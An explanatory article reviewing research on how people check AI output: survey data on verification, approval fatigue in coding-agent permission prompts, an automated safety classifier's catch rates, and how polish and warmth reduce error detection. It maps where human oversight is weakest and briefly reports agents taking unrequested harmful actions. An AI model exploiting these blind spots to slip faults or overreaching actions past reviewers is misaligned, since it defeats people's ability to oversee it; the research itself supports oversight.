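# Why human reviewers scrutinize some AI outputs and wave others through

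## How reviewers decide what to check

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced. The reviewer may be a paid rater scoring chatbot answers, a pathologist whose software has already estimated how much of a tissue sample is tumour, a programmer reading code an AI agent wrote, or someone at home who has asked a chatbot about a rash. Companies rely on this review to catch faults before they do harm, and AI developers also use people's verdicts to train their models.

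Scrutiny is the effort reviewers spend looking for faults. They cannot give every output the same amount, so they check some closely and let others through. Some of the outputs they let through contain plain mistakes, and some are misaligned, meaning they serve an aim other than the one their users or developers intended, such as looking good to a grader. One worry in AI safety is that misaligned outputs could be concentrated in low-scrutiny zones, which are classes of outputs where reviewers spend little effort or usually miss the faults.

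### People's own accounts

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an open-ended online survey about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, meaning answers that read well but are false. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people took part, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% reported that they always verify the answers, 51% that they verify selectively and 11% that they never do. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." A quarter said the decision depended on how serious a mistake would be. Participants said they would look up a claim for a university essay, but not simple facts or matters of no personal relevance.

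The share of people who say they check everything varies greatly with how the question is asked. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, also asked the American public an open question, and 13% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer wrote that they always check. In the same month, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Their questionnaire listed specific steps, such as searching online or opening the sources. Only 14 people always verified, 39 never did, and the rest fell in between. People probably overstate how much they check in such surveys. Ryser and colleagues noticed participants who claimed to verify everything but admitted trusting AI summaries without checking them.

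In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies from chat logs, all responding to answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. People may well check more often than this, because chat logs don't record what they look up in another window. The logs also don't establish that a check worked, since a user who disputes an answer may be wrong.

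### When a check pays

"I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one respondent to Kelley and colleagues wrote. Checking does use up some of the time that AI saves, so a reviewer who checks only some outputs isn't necessarily lazy.

Let p be the chance that an output contains an error, L the loss if the error gets through, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, and c the cost of the check, in the same unit as L. Without the check, the reviewer can expect to lose p × L. With it, the reviewer pays c for certain and still loses L whenever there is an error and the check misses it, which adds p × (1 − d) × L. The difference between the two is what the check gains, and it is positive when

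p × L × d > c.

Suppose a one-page brief has a 2% chance of containing a wrong figure, the damage would take ten hours (600 minutes) to undo, and a check catches seven in ten such errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.02 × 600 × 0.7 = 8.4 minutes, so a five-minute check is worth doing but a ten-minute check is not. If the chance of an error falls to 1%, the average saving is 4.2 minutes, and even the five-minute check takes more time than it saves.

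People seem to follow the formula roughly, even if they have never written it down. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted output without evaluating it. The users took more care over high-priority work, where L is large, and less when they were rushing, which raises c. They also took less care after a run of good results, which is a reason to lower their estimate of p.

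A reviewer can catch glaring errors with a quick read. To find others, according to the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the reviewer has to recompute, cross-check or call in an expert, which takes increasing effort. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory to work out when to stop. Suppose that finding an existing fault takes five minutes on average, and that the chance of not yet having found it falls exponentially with time. The reviewer then finds 63% of faults within five minutes and 86% within ten. Suppose also that a fault takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes to undo if not. Checking is then worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that a fault is present and still unfound has dropped to 0.85%.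 That takes a little over four minutes when 2% of drafts are faulty and about sixteen when 20% are.

An odd consequence follows. If a reviewer keeps to this rule, 0.85% of all drafts go out with a fault still in them, whether the model is good or poor. The better model shortens the review and leaves the finished work no cleaner, until the model is so good that checking stops paying at all. (The exact constancy depends on the exponential curve, and with other curves the figure drifts.)

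All of this assumes that the reviewer knows p. In the same example, a reviewer who underestimates the model's error rate tenfold spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra faults are counted. That holds when the true error rate is above roughly 8.5%. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested over-trust with a language model as the reviewer, not a person. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Estimating p accurately also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.85%, one has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

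### Cues that stand in for the chance of error

Hardly anyone does that. The base rate of error, meaning the share of outputs that are faulty before anyone reviews them, differs enormously between kinds of output. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, cites an audit in which 44.5% of the references in AI-drafted research proposals were fabricated, and another in which physicians judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. Ordinary users don't have such figures, so they go by signs instead. This works as long as the sign rises and falls with p or L. The importance of the topic is a good sign because it directly affects L. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% of people named high stakes as a reason to double-check.

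"It looks wrong" is a weaker sign. Among the respondents to Kelley and colleagues, 11% wrote that they check when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out that if an output contains only errors that are hard to spot, nothing prompts the check. Four other cues can similarly fail to track p and L.

Fluency is how easy an output is to read and how finished it looks, whatever its accuracy. A family may accept a weekend itinerary laid out in a neat table with walking times but check the same plan written in clumsy sentences, even though both versions send them to the museum on a day it is closed. An answer can also look more finished because it mentions evidence, even if it provides none. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they studied invoked research, reports or experts, while 1.33% included a written-out web address. In those logs, however,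 such language was associated with more checking and disputing, not less.

Prior plausibility, meaning how likely a claim seemed to the reviewer before any check, is often a good guide to what to check. A driver who knows that the coast is about two hours away accepts an answer of two hours ten minutes and looks again at an answer of five hours. This is reasonable because the driver's knowledge is evidence about the true travel time. The guide fails if that knowledge is out of date, for example because a bridge has closed, and it doesn't catch errors small enough to seem plausible.

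Self-relevance, the degree to which an output concerns a reviewer's own person, work or interests, can lead reviewers to overlook losses that fall on others. After a meeting, people check the AI-written minutes for their own names and tasks. They may miss a wrong deadline given to a colleague, even though it could cause a larger loss than any error in their own lines.

Motivated scrutiny is checking unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones. Someone whose chatbot works out that they owe €900 in tax does the sum again, and someone who hears of a €900 refund is more inclined to file the form. The chance of a slip in the arithmetic is the same in both cases. (Experimenters have looked for this asymmetry in people who take advice from AI.)

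### The vigilance account

Kubsch, who works on science education, explains how cues lead to more or less checking in terms of epistemic vigilance, Dan Sperber and colleagues' term for the evaluation of what other people tell us. In this account, every message triggers a fast, involuntary check of the source's manner and of the content against whatever beliefs the message brings to mind. This check produces a level of trust rather than a verdict of true or false, and that level determines how deeply the reader processes the claim. Deep checking takes effort, so the reader does it only when the need for it crosses a threshold, and otherwise lets the claim through. In the formula, the first check gives a rough estimate of p with almost no effort, and the threshold corresponds to c.

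Kubsch illustrates this with a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that some of the energy of motion turns into heat and sound as the ball deforms against the floor, the answer fits what the student knows, and the student can rightly move on. If it answers that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy does not vanish rejects the answer just as quickly. The hard case is an answer that cites the work-energy theorem and claims that gravity dissipates a little of the ball's energy by doing negative work on it during each ascent. This is false, because gravity does an equal amount of positive work on the way down. But the terminology lies outside the everyday ideas that the question brought to mind, so the fast check is inconclusive. A vigilant student takes that as a reason to investigate or ask someone, while a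 less vigilant one also notices it but accepts the answer because it sounds expert.

Hugo Mercier has used the same psychology to support an old objection, that people are hard to fool. Kubsch accepts this for human speakers, who damage their reputations when they are confident and wrong, but a language model's confident tone puts no reputation at risk. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Kubsch argues that training towards what readers like produces fluent, assured prose whether or not the content is right.

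Solid experiments support parts of this account. Readers slow down at claims that contradict their knowledge, even when they are told to ignore the contradiction, so the fast check seems real. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how disposed readers are to act on that check when an AI is confidently wrong. The account also deals mainly with fluency and prior plausibility, and only a little with what readers would like to be true.

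### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two older terms describe errors people can make when judging a machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough attention to contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias. Confirmation bias, which also occurs without machines, is the tendency to seek, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes.

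Automation bias and confirmation bias are easiest to tell apart when the reviewer forms a view before seeing the machine's output. Imagine a pathologist estimating what share of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, when the true figure is 60%. If she first estimates 60%, sees that the software's estimate is 30%, and lowers hers to 35%, she is showing automation bias. If she first estimates 30% and signs off with more confidence because the software's estimate is also 30%, she is showing confirmation bias, in a form researchers call false confirmation. Confirmation bias can also lead her to reject a correct output, as when she estimates 30% and dismisses the software's estimate of 60%.

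In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate alongside. Experts kept closer to the AI's estimate when it was near their own mistaken first estimate. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but weakened this link, which suggests that general reliance on the AI and favouring it when it confirms one's own error are separate biases. With so few participants, this conclusion is tentative.

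To tell the biases apart, a researcher needs a record of the reviewer's first judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study in pathology, cites a proposal to measure automation bias by counting only the cases in which a reviewer abandons a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion. That count is impossible when reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, as most chatbot users do. The biases can also reinforce each other. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, note that even highly trained judges may start out assuming that a system is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. Their deference to the machine is then a prior belief, and they interpret the evidence to fit it.

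### Why a rejection rate does not measure scrutiny

A company can easily log how often its reviewers reject AI output, but that rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check. Suppose they reject 30 outputs in 1,000. They may have caught every faulty output, or only a tenth of 300 faulty ones. They could also have rejected 30 sound outputs for clumsy wording and passed every faulty one.

The quantity that separates these cases is the miss rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer accepts. It is 0% in the careful case, 90% where the reviewers caught a tenth, and 100% where they rejected only sound work. Write b for the base rate of error, m for the miss rate and f for the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

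rejection rate = b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f.

One observed number is not enough to determine three unknowns. Comparisons between kinds of output have the same problem. For instance, programmers reject an AI agent's plans more often than its commands, but this may be because the plans are worse or because the programmers read them more closely.

Measuring the miss rate, m, requires outputs whose faults are already known, so researchers must either plant errors or audit the work afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in a study of 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests shown on screen. The instructions had explained that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects and handed over the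 other 43, a miss rate of 61%.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for resolved ones. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the rest, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Having just seen a failure may also have helped. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

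Miss rates measured with planted errors depend on the kind of error as much as on the reviewers. In a single experiment, between 25% and 92% of participants failed to resolve the silent defect, depending on the task. An experimenter who plants only easy errors will find a low miss rate.

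## Programmers reject plans but approve commands

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has two kinds of approval step. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A prompt shows the action, such as `npm test`, and the programmer allows or refuses it. A programmer can get dozens or even hundreds of these prompts in a day.

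In plan approval, the agent explores the project, describes the changes it proposes, and normally doesn't edit the code until the programmer accepts the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the programmer can approve the plan, with or without manually reviewing each edit afterwards, or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The two counts may cover different mixes of users and actions, because programmers can switch prompts off. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost any code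 run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. The 97% therefore leaves out many actions that nobody reviewed.

### One dangerous command per session

A rejection rate of 3% is not a miss rate, and it could be about right if nearly every command is harmless. To measure misses, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

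Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. In auto mode, it replaces the prompts.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while the tester refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

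| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier let through and 15% of those it blocked, so the same commands seem to have been hard for both.

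People checking their own agents might add more than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm anything of theirs, so their L in the formula for when a check is worthwhile was close to zero. They were also working on set tasks, so they had no intention of their own to compare a command with. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who has asked an agent to tidy up a set of changes knows whether that included overwriting the shared history.

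It is also unclear how much programming the testers do. They are called professional testers in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would have got past the classifier too.

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100%. Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test. The nearest figure for the classifier comes from March, when it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. For people, the usage data give a rough upper limit, because users who refuse 3% of all prompts can't be refusing much more than 3% of the harmless ones. These figures suggest that neither people nor the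 classifier block indiscriminately, but both come from other commands, and the classifier's figure is for an older version.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to data use. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and programmers who keep the manual prompts may do so because they work on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more trivial matters in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even with the same amount of serious harm.

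Anthropic published these results to defend making auto mode the default in a product it sells, so an independent replication would be useful, particularly of the exact catch rates. But the 13.6% figure would have to be very wrong for the results to show careful review.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic attributes the misses to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to get past 50 prompts. Even if fatigue within the session caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the misses, because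 testers also let through about 83% of the early commands, perhaps out of a habit they already had.

Programmers do describe such a habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About a third of those asked said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default, though nearly half said they read requests carefully. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Many are selective, with 76.6% saying they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers' results cast some doubt on how well that works, since a clearly dangerous command should have drawn the same scrutiny.

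General carelessness doesn't explain the habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and this was still true after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

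Programmers may have shifted some of their attention from approving commands to watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A programmer who watches the agent and steps in when it goes wrong is still reviewing its work, but may be too late to stop a command that deletes a database.

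If reviewers' attention declines with each prompt, extra prompts can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary safeguards, one that consults the programmer five times and another that does so hundreds of times. Under the second, the programmer is clicking "Approve" without reading by the three-hundredth harmless request, and lets a malicious action through. By the testers' figures, however, a programmer with only five prompts would still have about a five-in-six chance of missing it.

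### Rare dangers

Real dangers are also rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experts show the same effect. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary screening than in that session.

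*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a shift in the criterion, the amount of evidence people require before they report a target. When targets are rare, people can distinguish them from non-targets about as well as when targets are common, but they require more evidence to report one. They therefore miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

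Some of this shift is rational. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should flag an item only if the evidence for a target outweighs the odds against one. Those odds are 1 to 1 if half the items are targets and 99 to 1 if one in a hundred is. But a miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, and approving a dangerous command is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the threshold falls from 99 to about 0.1. The programmer should then refuse unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than ten to one.

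Feedback often strengthens the low-prevalence effect, because people who are repeatedly told they were right to find nothing come to expect nothing. Programmers get similar feedback when they approve commands, since the work continues and nothing visibly breaks, even if a command has just sent a password to a stranger. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the effect hard to remove. Planting errors for reviewers to catch may therefore not eliminate it.

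People catch far more threats when threats are common. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of them, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. They also refused many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which in the game only deleted files that the next build would recreate. A low criterion for calling a command a threat produces both many catches and many false alarms.

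*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a better balance among people outside the software industry. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the required ones. Their decisions varied widely by action. Only 7 of the 34 allowed a public post about their travels, while 30 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

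Neither result isolates the effect of rarity. The game's players knew that threats were coming, and Yan described each action in plain language and kept the session short. In the visual-search experiments, where people know what they are looking for, rarity raises the miss rate to 30–40%. Anthropic's testers missed 86.4%, so most of them were probably not looking for danger.

### What a command shows

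A programmer can compare a plan with what they asked for, but a command is often harder to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things to approve. The usual prompt, a raw one-line command, is among the least informative.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to clear out old build files and an agent that proposes `make clean && make`. The command runs instructions stored in a separate file, so it could delete only the build files in one project but the source code and its entire history in another. The approval prompt looks the same in both cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which an uninformative approval prompt played a part, and 80 in which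 users had let actions through automatically.

Reading an uninformative prompt is unlikely to reveal an error, so it can be reasonable to stop reading such prompts. But better information doesn't help people who don't look at it. Players of the approval game most often missed `npm run analyze`, which ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the log just above the prompt, but 64.7% approved the command anyway. Unclear prompts also can't explain the results of the tester study, where the danger was plain from the command itself.

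### How often plans need changing

Plans may also attract more objections because they contain more choices than commands do, such as which files to change, which library to use and how far to go. If users object to each choice as often as they refuse a command, 3% of the time, a plan with 16 independent choices has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97^16) of drawing at least one objection. The number 16 is chosen to fit the gap, but a plan could plausibly contain that many choices, so the gap could arise without any difference in scrutiny.

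Choosing "No, keep planning" is also the usual way to request a revision, so a user who sends back the first draft and accepts the second has rejected half of the plans. Refusing a command, by contrast, interrupts work already under way. Many people who see a plan have turned on plan mode because they wanted to discuss the approach first, whereas command prompts appear whether or not anyone wants them.

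Programmers mostly report noticing faults that a plan can reveal. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% mentioned an agent that had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

All four explanations probably contribute, but the published data don't show how much of the gap each one accounts for. Anthropic measured how often reviewers missed planted dangerous commands, but it planted no bad plans, so there is no comparable miss rate for plans.

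## Polished drafts and finished-looking documents

Someone who reads a plan knows the work hasn't started, but a report with a title, headings and a neat summary table looks finished even if the figures in the table are wrong. If that appearance alone leads reviewers to check less, an error is more likely to get through in a polished document than in rough notes.

### Finished output in Claude conversations

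The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January 2026. ("Fluency" here means users' skill with AI, not how easy a text is to read.) A language model recorded which of 11 skilled behaviours each conversation contained. Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool, in 1,209 of the conversations.

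Users directed Claude more closely in these conversations. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to specify a format (by 14.5 points). But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

Users in the artifact conversations also refined the output more often, by 9.7 points. Across the whole sample, users who refined the output were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not. One would therefore expect more questioning in the artifact conversations, and the gap in questioning would probably be wider among conversations with equal amounts of refining.

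Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but it also gives two innocent explanations. Facts may matter less in tasks that produce artifacts, since someone designing an app's layout needs fewer of them than someone writing a legal analysis. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, L may be small for a layout error, and running a program may be an easier and better check than asking Claude about it. Users chose what to ask for, so these data can't separate good reasons for asking less from a real drop in scrutiny.

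### The same proposal, rough and polished

An experimenter can separate the effect of polish from that of content by giving different people the same content in rough and polished form. Atlassian, which sells project-management and document-sharing software, did this with 903 knowledge workers. Each reviewed a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The researchers built two flaws into the proposal. It set up a self-help website but included no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

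One group read an unpolished version. A second group read a version that AI had polished by fixing the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. A third read the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

Reviewers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than reviewers of the rough one to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback.

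These are relative drops, and Atlassian doesn't give the underlying detection rates. If 50% of reviewers caught the missing plan in the rough version, 39% caught it in the polished one. If only 20% caught it in the rough version, about 16% caught it in the polished one. With roughly 300 reviewers per version, chance would rarely produce the larger difference but could well produce the smaller one. Atlassian calls the effect significant, but readers can't work out its absolute size from the published figures.

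Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. At that speed, the same number of words would take only 45% longer, so the polished version was probably wordier too. Reviewers may therefore have scrutinized it more, even though they missed flaws more often. The AI had made the proposal look more finished but no easier to read. Reviewers may have missed the flaws because the business language hid them, rather than because they were less careful.

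The label made the polished draft seem less finished without simplifying its language, which helps separate the effects of look and wording. Atlassian reports that the label almost entirely removed the effect of polish. The share of reviewers who thought the polished draft was highly finalized was 37% without the label and 21% with it, compared with about 15% for the rough draft (implied by Atlassian's ratios). Reviewers were also about as willing to criticize the labelled draft as the rough one. This suggests that the finished look mattered more than the wording. However, the request for feedback may have had the same effect without the label, and Atlassian doesn't say how many reviewers of the labelled draft caught each flaw.

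Reluctance to criticize a colleague's hard work was probably not the main cause. Reviewers of the polished draft were 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort, but the labelled draft scored slightly higher for effort (69% against 64%), and reviewers were willing to criticize it.

In Atlassian's study of 903 people, entry-level staff and people under 30 caught far fewer flaws in the polished version, while polish made little difference for managers and people over 45. Atlassian concludes that experience protects reviewers. That may be right, but once participants are divided by version and then by age or rank, the groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect on managers and older reviewers. Atlassian also ran the study itself and used a language model to code the reviewers' written answers. The study is good evidence that polish can make some reviewers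 miss more flaws, but only weak evidence for the size of that effect.

### When lighter editing does no harm

Researchers who don't know where a text came from also change it less if it is polished. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked people with relevant expertise to edit human-written and AI-generated abstracts for a mock conference, with incentives to get them accepted. When the editors didn't know the source, they made fewer changes to the AI abstracts, which they found more readable. PhD-level editors changed the AI text more than the others did. When the editors knew the source, they edited both kinds about equally, mainly because they changed the human-written abstracts less.

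Other experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing their source. When the editors hadn't known the source either, abstracts that began as AI text did about as well as those written by people. The AI versions may have needed less work. Readability is part of an abstract's quality, so it is a fair reason to edit less. The experiment can't show whether the editors would also have overlooked a false result in a readable abstract, because the researchers didn't plant any.

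### Eloquence, warmth and tone

*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether eloquent language affects how well experts catch errors in AI advice. Professionals receive advice that varies in eloquence but contains the same analysis and the same logical error, so any difference in how often they find the error would be due to the language. The researchers suspect that eloquent explanations lead experts to stop analysing too early. But they presented the study as research in progress, with no results, so it isn't yet evidence that eloquence has this effect.

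*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested warmth, another feature of style. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might name Asian elephants, rather than bottlenose dolphins, as the first non-primates shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

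Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person; 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = .030). The researchers interpret this as a subconscious nudge towards the chatbot when sources conflict. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance (p = .057), so warmth may have increased agreement with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth also didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers, possibly because some people who chose the chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. One modest result among several tests isn't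 strong evidence, and an emoji doesn't make a text look finished. Still, the result raises the possibility that style affects which answer people accept without changing how much they check.

Experiments on other features of presentation give a mixed picture:

- Speed: in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), people rated AI text highest when it appeared at about 600 words a minute, slightly faster than they would normally read.
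- Length and layout: *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compares posts before and after an AI rewrote them. The rewritten posts had 42% more words and 92% more paragraphs on average, but readers found them no more trustworthy.
- Detail and confidence: Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate their belief in various statements before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident ones made fewer people change sides.

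None of these experiments measured how many errors readers missed. The detailed responses in the last experiment also contained more facts, statistics and citations, which can be good reasons to change one's mind. But together, the experiments are evidence against a simple rule that people believe a text more when it is more polished or assured.

### Cognitive surrender

People may also accept an AI's answer because they defer to AI in general, regardless of how the answer is written. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Its three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample, and 9,593 trials.

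Participants solved seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to an AI assistant could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

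In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77.0% against 65.3%), even though the assistant was wrong about half the time.

Across all three experiments, participants who consulted a faulty assistant accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. These percentages exclude the puzzles for which people never opened the assistant, which were nearly half. With those included, people followed a faulty assistant on roughly 40% of the puzzles for which they had one.

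The assistant did not cause all of these errors. People working alone in the first experiment got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. Some participants may have reached the wrong answer first and then taken the assistant's answer as confirmation. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm done by access to a faulty assistant.

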